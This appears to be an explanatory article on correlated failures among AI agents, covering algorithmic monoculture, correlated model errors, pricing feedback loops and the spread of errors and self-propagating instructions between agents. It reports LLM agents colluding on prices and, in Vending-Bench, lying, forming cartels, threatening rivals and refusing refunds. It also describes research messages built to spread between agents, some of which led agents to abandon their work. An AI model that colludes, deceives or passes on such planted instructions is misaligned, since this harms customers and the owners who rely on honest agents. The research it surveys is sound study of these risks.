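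Agents in a writing workshop that were given no guidance on subject repeatedly titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When the researchers asked each agent in a group to make something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images) or a compiler that can compile itself. These agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

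The researchers also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but everyone does badly if they all do it. The agents, which could communicate, settled on the same strategy and all betrayed one another at the same time, which ruined their scores. In a pricing game, agents instead kept prices up together.

Anthropic's explanation is that agents differ only in their model, the program that runs them and the text they have been given. If all three are similar, the agents will act similarly, even when they have countless options. They can make the same choice without copying one another, as the 18 apparently did.

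The researchers picked out these striking examples, mostly without saying how often the same thing happened in other runs. They also didn't give 30 human programmers the same brief to see how much people's choices would vary. Anthropic expects agents in the world to differ more than these did, because they will have different histories and presumably won't all be Claude. It still expects them to act much more alike than people would when many face the same situation. That seems right for newly installed agents with the default checklist and an empty memory, but less certain for agents with months of their own notes.

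### Many firms, one algorithm

Economists and computer scientists studied a similar problem before AI agents became common. They call it algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a region that plants a single crop and can lose all of it to one disease. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that sharing an algorithm can make overall outcomes worse even when nothing unexpected happens.

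In one model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm that is available to both. The firms choose in random order, and the second takes the best remaining candidate on its list. If both use the algorithm, the second firm hires from the same ranking as the first, including any errors in it. If the firms rank independently, the second hire is based on a separate assessment of the remaining candidates. Under fairly mild conditions, there is always a level of accuracy at which each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, but the added accuracy doesn't make up for losing the independent ranking. Both firms then adopt the algorithm, and together they hire worse people than they would have with the human evaluators. A nearly perfect algorithm would avoid this problem because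 its second choice would also be right.

Sharing an algorithm can also harm the people it judges. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) measured how often every system fails the same individual, compared with chance. If three firms each wrongly reject 10% of applicants, chance alone would have all three reject one applicant in 1,000. If the real figure is 20 in 1,000, their measure is 20, because that is 20 times the chance rate. They found that systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often. To their surprise, building systems on the same general-purpose model had mixed effects. Retraining the whole model for each task gave less uniform results than training only a small layer on top. Most owners of AI agents write instructions without retraining the model, so their agents may well give more uniform results, though these experiments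 used much older models and didn't test that.

Two papers question whether monoculture is harmful on balance. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that the shared system could be an ensemble, which combines many separate assessments. In its simulations, firms that shared an ensemble hired best, firms with separate algorithms came close behind, and firms that shared a single ordinary algorithm did worst. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a limit on the losses in another hiring model and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. Both papers deal with the average quality of matches in a market. Neither model includes anything like a payment service that stops working once enough requests arrive, so the results give little reason to worry less about overload.

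### Whether different models make different mistakes

The obvious precaution is to use models from several companies. How much this helps depends on how often those models make mistakes in the same situations.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed.

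Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a model picked at random, around 20% got none, though some of them were presumably unsuitable. In a fuller version, each firm had one job to fill. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all the firms shared one model, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from.

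Later studies express the overlap as an effective number, the number of fully independent models whose average would vary as little as the group's. It equals *n* divided by the bracket in the variance formula, 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) applies this to rough numerical estimates, and Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, apply it to models that judge which of two answers is better.

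| Group | Correlation of errors | Worth how many independent ones |
|---|---|---|
| 30 estimates from one small model | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| 30 estimates from different small models | 0.59 | 1.65 |
| 10 judges built on five small open models | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| 3 leading judges: GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 11 judges, leading and small together | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Some of this correlation could arise because certain questions are hard for every model. But when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, as measured by the small models' results, the leading models' errors remained about as closely correlated. Errors were much less correlated between leading and small models, which is why the mixed group comes out best in the table. However, the mixed group wasn't always more accurate. By majority vote, the three leading judges were right 93% of the time on one dataset and the mixed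 group 92%. On a second dataset, the mixed group was right 71% of the time and the leading judges 68%.

Forecasting studies report even closer agreement, though their figures are harder to interpret. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. He measured error as the gap between the forecast and what happened, so two forecasters who both knew the exact odds would have identical errors. The 0.77 figure therefore probably overstates how many flaws the models share. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.42 for events before the models' training ended and 0.62 for events afterward. If that holds more widely, models differ least on new events, when a second opinion would be most useful.

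Pairwise correlations can also hide the worst case, as the two patterns of failure among 1,000 agents showed. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, counted how often 67 models from 21 providers all failed at once. On a standard mathematics test, they all failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, more than twice the rate expected from the pairwise correlations. Seventeen is a small number, and some of those problems may have faulty answer keys, which would make every model appear wrong. Voting cannot produce the right answer to a question that every model gets wrong. Chen concludes that combining models helps when they fail on different questions, and that simply adding more models does little.

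Voting among models often fails to select the right answer even when at least one model has it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

Most of this research is about asking several models the same question, not about whether running 1,000 separate agents on different models would stop them all failing on the same day. If their failures were as closely linked as the small models' estimates, dividing the agents equally among three models would modestly reduce the standard deviation of the number of failures, from about 95 to 83. The standard deviation for real agents would probably be much lower to begin with, because they work on different tasks. None of these studies measured how correlated failures are among agents doing separate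 jobs.

Using different models also wouldn't fix problems caused by a shared timer or shared information. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) tested three models that decided how bets on real events had turned out. Combining them raised accuracy by about one percentage point, but the gain would have been about nine points if their errors had been independent. The models often failed together because the evidence they had retrieved was ambiguous, incomplete or misleading. Similarly, purchasing agents running on three different models will probably all order the wrong amount if they read the same faulty stock list.

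## Feedback between agents in markets

If purchasing agents with the same faulty stock list all buy in one market, their mistaken orders move the price. Each agent reacts to the new price the next time it wakes up. The original mistake may fade, or it may grow until somebody steps in, depending on how strongly and quickly the agents react.

### When a disturbance grows

Suppose each round of a feedback loop multiplies some quantity by *k*. The feedback is amplifying if *k* is above 1 and damping if *k* is below 1. After *n* rounds, the quantity is *k* to the power *n* times its original size. In 50 rounds, it grows to about 117 times its original size if *k* is 1.1, or shrinks to about half a percent of that size if *k* is 0.9.

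Adding agents can change *k* even if none of them changes its behaviour. Suppose a product normally costs $100 and the price drops to $90. Each agent buys when the price is below normal and sells when it is above, trading enough to close a fifth of the gap. With one agent, the gap shrinks to 80% of its size each round, so *k* is 0.8. Five agents acting at once close the gap exactly. Ten agents push the price up to $110, then back down to $90, and keep repeating this cycle. Their *k* is −1, and the minus sign means that the price lands on the other side of normal. With fifteen agents, *k* is −2, so the gap doubles every round.

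Delay makes this worse. If the five agents act on the previous round's price, they keep buying for a round after the gap has closed, and the price swings between $90 and $110 indefinitely.

| Number of agents | Acting on the current price | Acting on the previous round's price |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | gap shrinks by 60% a round | swings shrink by about 23% a round |
| 5 | gap closes in one round | swings stay the same size |
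| 6 | small overshoot, then settles | swings grow by about 10% a round |
| 10 | swings stay the same size | swings grow by about 41% a round |

An owner who tests one of these agents alone will see it steady the price. To predict what the group will do, the owner would have to know how many others are running and how old their information is.

### A textbook for $23.7 million

Two simple pricing programs produced an amplifying loop on Amazon in April 2011. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* describes how a researcher in Eisen's biology lab at Berkeley tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print developmental biology book. Used copies started at $35.54, but the only two new copies cost more than a million dollars each, and both prices were higher the next day.

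Eisen kept watching and worked out the pattern. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook's price rose to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. One full round therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268,

a rise of about 27%. Starting from $100, some 52 rounds of this lead to the $23,698,655.93 that bordeebook was asking at the peak on 18 April. The $100 is a guess, but the arithmetic fits the prices that Eisen recorded. Profnath was asking $1,730,045.91 when the laboratory first looked and must have been asking about $18.7 million at the peak, which is ten rounds later at this rate.

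Each rule made sense for the seller that used it. Profnath evidently wanted to be the cheapest by a tiny margin. Eisen's best guess is that bordeebook didn't have the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if anyone placed an order, so it needed a price high enough to cover that purchase. Neither program had an upper limit. A limit in either one would have stopped both prices from rising. For example, if profnath's price had stayed at $200, bordeebook's would have stayed at about $254.

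On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97. The loop probably did little harm, since buyers could see that the prices were absurd. A language model setting prices would probably identify them as absurd too. But it might accept a 27% increase that keeps its price in line with a competitor's, especially if it starts each session with today's prices and no record of last month's.

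### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of the loss in the next fifteen minutes. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) note in *The Flash Crash* that no news could explain this.

The SEC and the CFTC, which regulate US securities and futures, published a joint report on the crash that autumn. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes it at length. The report traces the crash to the market for the E-mini, a contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index and was then worth about $50,000. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started an automated program to sell 75,000 of these contracts. The program was set to sell at a target rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how fast it had to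 sell.

This rule could create a loop, because the program's own sales generated more trading. Volume counts every trade, even when fast traders pass the same contract back and forth. If each contract the fund sold had led to about eleven further trades by others, the program would have had to sell one more contract under the 9% rule, and *k* would have reached 1.

In 13 minutes the program sold about 35,000 contracts. By 2:45:28, buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. The fall had also spread to shares, because arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, were buying the cheap contracts and selling the corresponding shares.

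Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade that day and the three days before, from more than 15,000 accounts. They identified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders, which buy and sell rapidly all day and hold very little at any moment. Together, these traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and a larger group of slower market makers never held more than 1,500. But as the price fell, long-term investors sold about 34,000 more contracts than other long-term investors bought. The high-frequency traders could not absorb the difference and did not try to. Shortly before the price reached its low, they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price dropped further.

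The link between the high-frequency traders' holdings and the price was statistically the same during the fall as on the previous days. Kirilenko and colleagues draw no causal conclusion from this, but it matters for anyone who tests agents one at a time. Someone studying those 16 accounts on an ordinary Wednesday would have seen the same behaviour they showed during Thursday's collapse.

### Who or what caused it

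The official report treats the fund's sale as the trigger. CME Group (2010), which runs the futures exchange, objected on the day the report appeared. By its figures, the fund accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes, and sold more than half its contracts while the price was recovering. The exchange was defending its own market, but its figures suggest the loop through the 9% rule was weaker than the worst case, since others did most of the selling in those minutes. Kirilenko and colleagues are not independent of the official account. All four had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and the official report drew on an early version of their paper.

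A second suspect was Navinder Sarao, a British trader. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), Sarao admitted that he tried to push the price down that day by running a program that placed large sell orders he meant to cancel. These orders made up 20–29% of all visible sell orders, and he cancelled them about five minutes before the low point. The court found that he contributed to the imbalance between buyers and sellers, which is weaker than finding that he caused the crash. UC Santa Cruz (2016) reports that Aldrich and colleagues, two of them from that university, think he was most likely not responsible.

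Menkveld (2017) emphasises the link between markets. In normal times, arbitrageurs buy from a large seller in one market and resell in others, which connects the seller to buyers in those markets. If the arbitrageurs stop, the seller has only the local buyers, and the price can fall suddenly.

These explanations are mostly compatible. A large sale, false orders and a broken link between markets could all have reduced the number of willing buyers on the same afternoon. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* argues that the debate about the cause misses the point. That seems right if the aim is to learn about agents, because the fund's program and the high-frequency traders' programs apparently worked as designed.

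### What trading halts can do

At 2:45:28 an automatic rule stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the pause, and the market reopened with an auction. The price stopped falling and began to recover. CME Group credits the pause with giving traders time to supply the missing buy orders. The timing supports that, although nobody can check what the price would have done without the pause.

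The pause covered only the E-mini. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 other securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Halting every product separately can also cause confusion. The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports 1,278 halts in 327 exchange-traded products on 24 August 2015. According to the SEC's preliminary account, trading rules and opening procedures made that day's volatility worse.

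A trading halt may bring on the fall it is meant to stop if traders rush to sell before the market closes. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which volatility rises sharply as the market nears the threshold, making a halt more likely, and finds support for this in trading data. In January 2016, China's market hit its thresholds on two of the first four trading days, and the authorities suspended the circuit breaker. The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry body, found the opposite in the four American market-wide halts of March 2020. Traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts, and returns on average stabilised afterwards. The effect may well depend on how close the threshold is to ordinary price movements.

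A halt pauses the rounds, and it helps only if someone who would change the multiplier *k* can act before they resume. Five seconds was long enough for trading firms with programs watching the market, but an agent with a 30-minute heartbeat would miss a halt that short. Agents that trade by email or through ordinary web shops also have no exchange that could call a halt.

### How prices stay high without an agreement

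A damping loop can also be harmful if it preserves a bad state of affairs. Suppose two sellers each earn $500 a day when both charge a high price and $100 a day when they compete. A seller that undercuts the other earns $900 a day until its rival responds. If the rival cuts its price the next day, the first seller has gained $400 once and then loses $400 each day the low prices last. By the second day of low prices, it is worse off than if it had left its price alone.

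Fast pricing programs make undercutting even less attractive. If the rival's agent checks prices every 30 minutes, the extra profit from a price cut is at most a forty-eighth of $400, or about $8. Because the rival responds to any cut so quickly, both sellers learn to leave the price alone, and customers go on paying too much. Economists call this tacit collusion because the sellers never need to discuss it.

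*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that pricing programs can learn to collude by trial and error. The simulated sellers used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries actions and keeps a running estimate of the reward from each. The programs could not communicate, but they consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a limited time, and then both gradually returned to the high price. The result held when the researchers varied costs, demand and the number of sellers.

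Q-learning programs need a great deal of practice, which would be expensive in a real market, but language models need none because they already have general knowledge about business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had models set prices for profit in a simulated market. The agents quickly settled above the competitive price without being told to collude, and their written reasoning suggested they were trying to avoid price wars. Small differences in the wording of the instructions substantially changed how high prices went, so an owner could cause or reduce the problem without realising.

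Sellers can also divide up a market. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which firms run by language models with persistent memory came to specialise in different products, again without messaging one another. Each firm then faced less competition for its own product.

### Newer agents in simulated markets

The pricing game that Anthropic reported in August 2026 was played both with and without a private channel between the agents. Three to eight agents sold the same product, which cost each of them 10 wholesale, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. In theory, sellers in such a game undercut one another until the price is close to 10. With a private channel, the agents began to collude almost at once. In the first round, one wrote that a price war would burn everyone's margin, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

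When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public board of listings. Anthropic describes this as collusion too. Matching prices alone would not prove collusion, because sellers who compete fiercely also end up at the same price. The better test is how far above 10 the price stayed, but Anthropic gives no figure.

Agents have behaved worse in Vending-Bench Arena, an Andon Labs test in which several agents run competing simulated vending-machine businesses. Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that Claude often "lies, forms illegal cartels, threatens rivals, and refuses to pay refunds" there. Anthropic attributed this to the model's training on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents. When it left both out of Claude Opus 4.8's training, the behaviour disappeared.

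Competition between capable models therefore doesn't inevitably produce this behaviour, which is encouraging. But Anthropic removed both parts together, so the result doesn't show which one caused the behaviour. An agent without such training may also be easier to exploit. Claudius, which had real customers and no rivals, lost money by giving discounts to nearly anyone who asked.

### Whether this would happen in a real market

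Most of these experiments use nearly identical sellers, unlike real markets. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) examines sellers that differ in patience or in how much they can see of one another's past prices. Its model predicts that differences in patience make high prices harder to sustain, because the impatient seller undercuts. In the example with $500 a day, if the rival never returns to the high price after being undercut, a seller who values a dollar tomorrow at less than 50 cents today would do better to undercut.

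This is a good reason not to apply the experimental prices directly to real markets. It is less reassuring if many sellers run agents on the same model with similar instructions, because the agents would again be alike enough to make correlated failure likely. Real owners also rarely tell an agent to value tomorrow's profit half as much as today's.

Older pricing software gives some evidence from real markets. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted such software. This is consistent with tacit collusion, though the researchers had to infer from pricing patterns which stations used the software. Programs already react to one another on Amazon's marketplace too, where automated repricing is widespread, according to *Institutional AI*.

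Language models are now beginning to do this kind of work. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* cites Delta Air Lines' announcement that it uses generative AI to set some of its domestic fares. On the buying side, *Institutional AI* describes research from 2026 in which online platforms and sellers separately learned strategies that exploited the biases of AI shopping agents, harming the people those agents were shopping for. Neither example shows that language-model sellers have raised prices together outside an experiment.

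### What competition law can reach

American and European competition law forbids rivals to agree on prices but generally allows a seller to look at a rival's public price and independently match it. The two halves of Anthropic's experiment fall on either side of this line. Private messages that set minimum prices would be strong evidence of an agreement if people had written them. Silent matching through a public board might cost customers just as much without giving a court any evidence of an agreement. Even with the messages, it is unclear whether owners have agreed to anything if their agents did so without being asked.

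Regulators could instead require AI agents to be certified before they make market decisions. A position paper cited in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) argues that the risk of collusion justifies this requirement. A certifier would have to test each agent against similar agents, because an agent that matches its rivals' prices does no harm when a rival always undercuts it.

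A ban on pricing programs would also have drawbacks. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, summarises the case for allowing them. Some evidence suggests that software which tracks the market helps rents fall faster in a downturn, and in some theoretical models better forecasts give cartel members more incentive to cheat. The theoretical result weighs against the collusion results, but it concerns sellers who forecast demand well, while the language-model experiments mostly hold demand fixed.

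### Separate markets and slower ones

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose designing markets for agents before such markets emerge unplanned. They call such a market a sandbox economy and ask how permeable it should be, meaning how easily money and effects pass between it and the human economy. They expect that, without deliberate design, agents will end up trading in a highly permeable one. In a less permeable market, agents might bargain for computing time using credits that they can't spend elsewhere, so a crash would destroy only credits. But an agent in a sealed market can't buy its owner a train ticket, and much of the demand for agents is for errands like that.

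A milder measure is to limit how often agents may act. Economists have proposed a similar measure for stock exchanges, called frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for a short interval and then executes them together. This takes away the advantage of being a fraction of a second faster.

A limit on how often agents can change prices leaves *k* unchanged but gives people more time to notice a problem. The Amazon loop ran once a day, so its 52 rounds from $100 would have taken over seven weeks. Two agents repricing every 30 minutes would finish the same rounds in 26 hours, which could fall on a weekend. A daily limit would also weaken tacit collusion, because a seller that undercuts its rival would keep the full $400, instead of $8, before the rival could respond. However, prices would respond more slowly to real shortages, and a daily limit would be useless for goods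 like electricity, whose value changes by the hour.

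## Errors and instructions that pass from agent to agent

Agents exchange text as well as prices. Other agents can do little with a price except react to it, but text can contain false statements and instructions. An agent that accepts a false statement may repeat it, so the error can reach agents that never had contact with the one that made it.

### How one agent's output becomes another's input

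Suppose an invoice agent misreads a holiday notice and concludes that a supplier has closed for good. It might message the purchasing agent or change the supplier's entry in the team's shared file. If it also updates a public trade directory, other companies' agents may find the claim there. It may also record the closure in its own memory.

The route affects how long the error lasts. A message usually does its damage once, when the recipient reads it, but a file or web page misleads readers until somebody corrects it. A note in the agent's own memory can bring the error back after everyone else has corrected it. Whatever the route, the next agent probably sees only the conclusion, without the holiday notice that would expose the mistake.

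*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how such errors can pass unnoticed from agent to agent, often with broader consequences at each step. It cites Barrak's study of a team with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed initial plan was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received.

### The reproduction number

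Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease with a reproduction number, and the same idea works here. It is the average number of further agents to which one affected agent passes an error or instruction:

reproduction number = contacts × chance that each contact adopts it.

If an agent's error reaches six others and each has a 10% chance of believing it, the error spreads to an average of 0.6 more agents, which is its reproduction number. Those agents spread it to an average of 0.36 more, and so on. The average total, including the first agent, is 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5.

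If the owners instead connect each agent to twelve others and nothing else changes, including how readily each agent accepts an error, the reproduction number is 1.2. The twentieth generation alone then has 1.2 to the power 20, or about 38 agents, and by that point about 225 agents have had the error. If each generation takes one 30-minute heartbeat, this takes ten hours.

These figures are averages, and most errors would spread much less. If each affected agent passes an error to an average of 1.2 others, with the number varying purely by chance, about 69% of errors die out by themselves. The remaining 31% account for the growth, so an owner who has seen several errors die out can't conclude that the next one will.

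The simple formula also assumes an endless supply of unaffected agents. In a company with 30 agents, the twentieth generation can't contain 38. As an error spreads, more contacts are with agents that already have it, so growth slows. In a standard epidemic model where agents mix at random and each passes the error on for only one generation, an error with a reproduction number of 1.2 eventually affects about 31% of a large population. Real agents tend to deal repeatedly with the same few partners, which would usually slow the spread further.

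Agents that check what they read change the result too. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models this with two probabilities. In each round, an affected agent passes the error to each contact with probability β, and gets rid of it with probability δ. Early on, the error spreads if β times the number of contacts is greater than δ. (The exact condition replaces the number of contacts with the largest eigenvalue of the network, which is the same thing when every agent has equally many.) Since an agent keeps the error for 1/δ rounds on average, the reproduction number becomes

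β × contacts / δ.

If an agent has ten contacts, a 2% chance of passing the error to each and a 10% chance of being corrected, the reproduction number is 2. Raising the chance of correction to 25% lowers the reproduction number to 0.8, and the error dies out.

The model's curves closely matched the growth of errors in teams organised in several ways, although the researchers had fitted its parameters to those same teams. Errors built up quickly when one central agent relayed everything, and more slowly in decentralised teams. The model's single correction rate is also a simplification, since a wrong total is easier to spot than a wrong assumption. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), researchers still don't know in general when interaction between agents amplifies errors and when it dampens them.

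### Texts that pass through many hands

Errors can also arise as information is passed along. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 BuzzFeed news articles in different styles, such as for teenagers or with a humorous tone. After each rewrite, they asked the model ten factual questions about the original article. It answered about 96% correctly at the start and under 60% by the eighth rewrite, a loss of about 6% of the remaining correct answers each time.

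GPT-3.5 is now a very old model, and some of the loss of facts was a natural result of the task. A humorous version for teenagers may reasonably leave out a date, and an omitted fact is less harmful than a false one. A fairer test would include an instruction to keep every fact.

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had 19 models edit documents from 52 fields, including accounts, recipes and subtitles. They paired each edit with another that should undo it. For instance, a model split a ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merged them back in date order, which should have restored the original ledger. After 20 edits, counting the reversals, the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had degraded an average of 25% of the content. The average for all 19 was 50%. Each edit took place in a new session, so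 the test is a good stand-in for a file that passes from one agent to the next.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.8% after two edits and 80.9% at the end. It would have ended at 72% if each later pair of edits had done proportionally as much harm as the first. Later edits did less harm on average, perhaps because the most fragile content went first. Short tests were a poor guide to other models' final scores as well. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits, at 91.5% and 91.1%, but finished at 48.3% and 64.1%.

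Four of the models did about six points worse on average when given tools to edit files and run code, though the software connecting them to the tools was basic. Python code was the only field in which most models kept the documents intact. Newer models have replaced all of these and may well do better, but an owner would have to test a long chain to find out.

### Whether a checker in the team helps

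Researchers at Google and MIT compared single agents with four kinds of team on tasks such as financial analysis, web research and programming (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*). They gave every arrangement the same tools and a matched computing budget. The table shows the share of tasks solved and what the study calls trace-level error amplification.

| Arrangement | How the agents work | Error amplification | Tasks solved |
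|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | alone | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Independent | separately, with outputs joined at the end | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Decentralised | by debating with one another | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Centralised | under one agent that assigns and checks work | 4.4 | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | under a central agent, with some direct contact | 5.1 | 45.2% |

The revised paper defines the 17.2 figure as the extra work caused by failures of coordination, which the researchers estimated from the amount of text the agents produced. In *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a summary for Google's research blog, Kim and Liu (2026) incorrectly described it as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. The independent agents never communicated, so they can't have passed errors to one another.

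Single agents failed 53% of tasks and independent teams failed 63%, a ratio of about 1.2. The paper puts such ratios at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. In a separate count of factual errors, teams whose members checked one another's work made 22.7% fewer than single agents, and independent teams made 4.6% more. The study therefore supports the claim that checking catches errors, but not the claim that teams without checking multiply errors seventeenfold.

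The agent that checks everyone's work is usually a hub, and *From Spark to Fire* found that errors spread fastest through hubs. This agent can catch a worker's mistake before others see it, but its own mistakes go to the whole team. An owner would probably do best to have another agent or a person check the hub's plan before the workers receive it.

### Whom agents believe

Whether an agent adopts an error depends partly on how it judges its sources. Anthropic tested this in August 2026 by making Claude models rely on four scripted "scouts". In one version, the model had to choose routes it couldn't see, and each scout reported on part of the map. One scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the model that any scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted the honest scouts' reports.

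As the scout lied more often, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Newer models generally came closer to the best possible policy, which was to ignore the scout once contradictions showed it was lying. The test didn't include a scout that told the truth until a lie mattered, which would be harder to catch.

Another test measured the opposite skill. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, but facts that only individual agents held should have led the group to the right one. A single agent given all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did so about 85% of the time, but groups of the other models managed only 17% to 36%, below the 50% expected from chance. The discussion mostly confirmed what the agents already believed,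 as it often does among people.

In terms of the reproduction number, a model that trusts a liar is likely to adopt errors, and a group that ignores its one well-informed member is unlikely to correct them. Anthropic points out that making agents more sceptical would help them resist the liar but make the groups perform worse. Mythos 5 did best on both tests, though, so better judgement can evidently improve both. Anthropic thinks agents will also need something like the reputations, courts and peer review that help people decide whom to trust.

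### Instructions on a network for agents

An instruction can spread further than a false statement because it can include a request to pass it on. The obvious place to look for such spread is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents with tens of thousands of members at its peak.

Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, analysed 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments by 14,490 agents. They classified 18.4% of the posts as likely to prompt action. Replies to those posts were more likely to contain warnings than replies to other posts, and the posts drew slightly fewer endorsements. Manik and Wang see this as an early sign that agents regulate one another without human moderators.

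The evidence for that is weak. A post counted as likely to prompt action if it contained one word or phrase from a list that included "use", "should" and "how to", so the 18.4% includes a lot of harmless advice. The study also identified warnings by keyword, and a discussion of computer security would naturally contain both commands and words like "unsafe", even if nobody was correcting anybody. The data had only about one comment for every seven posts, so at least 85% of posts drew no reply. Manik and Wang acknowledge they don't know whether any agent carried out the instructions.

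Manik and Wang also assume that agents wrote everything, although an owner can tell an agent exactly what to post. If people prompted many of the posts, the data partly show how people behave. Timing might help separate prompted posts from those the agents made on their own, since an agent that posts only when its heartbeat wakes it should do so at fairly regular intervals. They didn't test this.

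### Instructions designed to spread

Researchers have also tried to create instructions that spread. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 simulation by Gu and colleagues in which one manipulated image could affect a network of up to a million agents. The number of steps needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of agents. A reproduction number above 1 would produce this pattern. For example, if the affected group starts with one agent and doubles each round, it passes a million after 20 rounds.

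*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) points out that in attacks of this kind, a shared memory system copies what it receives word for word, whether or not the agents are persuaded. The researchers wanted to know whether agents would choose to pass on an idea, so they had a language model write and repeatedly revise messages, keeping those that spread best. Some messages promoted a belief, such as the importance of protecting whales or the supremacy of AI over people. Others asked for actions ranging from saving an advertisement to deleting files.

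In one experiment, a single affected agent joined five others on a programming project. Harmless beliefs spread more easily than harmful ones. A message about AI supremacy spread among Gemini 3 Flash agents, some of which abandoned their work for it, but not among Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4 agents. The spread dropped sharply when the affected agent could contact only one other agent, which would have had to pass the message to the rest.

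A second experiment paired agents and wiped their conversations between meetings, so a message could survive only in files. The chance of adoption, measured directly, was 55% when the affected agent had the message in the file that the program loads into every session, and 17% when it was in another file. By the reproduction formula, the message needs about two contacts per agent to keep spreading in the first case and about six in the second. Most failures in the second case happened because the agent started a session and never mentioned the message. An owner could therefore slow such a message considerably by preventing agents from editing their own standing instructions.

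The researchers' original messages sometimes changed as they spread. In one chain, a message about American dominance gradually became a note about the importance of the agents' Linux computers. The new version spread just as well, so counting affected agents would not have shown that the original idea had disappeared.

Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but limited for now. A short warning in an agent's instructions about self-spreading ideas reduced adoption to almost nothing, even when the researchers tried to develop messages that would overcome the warning. Warned agents often persuaded the affected agent to delete the message. Agents with work to do also spread messages less, mostly because the work distracted them. On a local copy of Moltbook, spreading messages this way failed completely unless the researchers combined the message with ordinary malicious software,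 and even then it had only moderate success with one model. On the real Moltbook, they found several attempts to spread such messages but no sign that any had spread widely.

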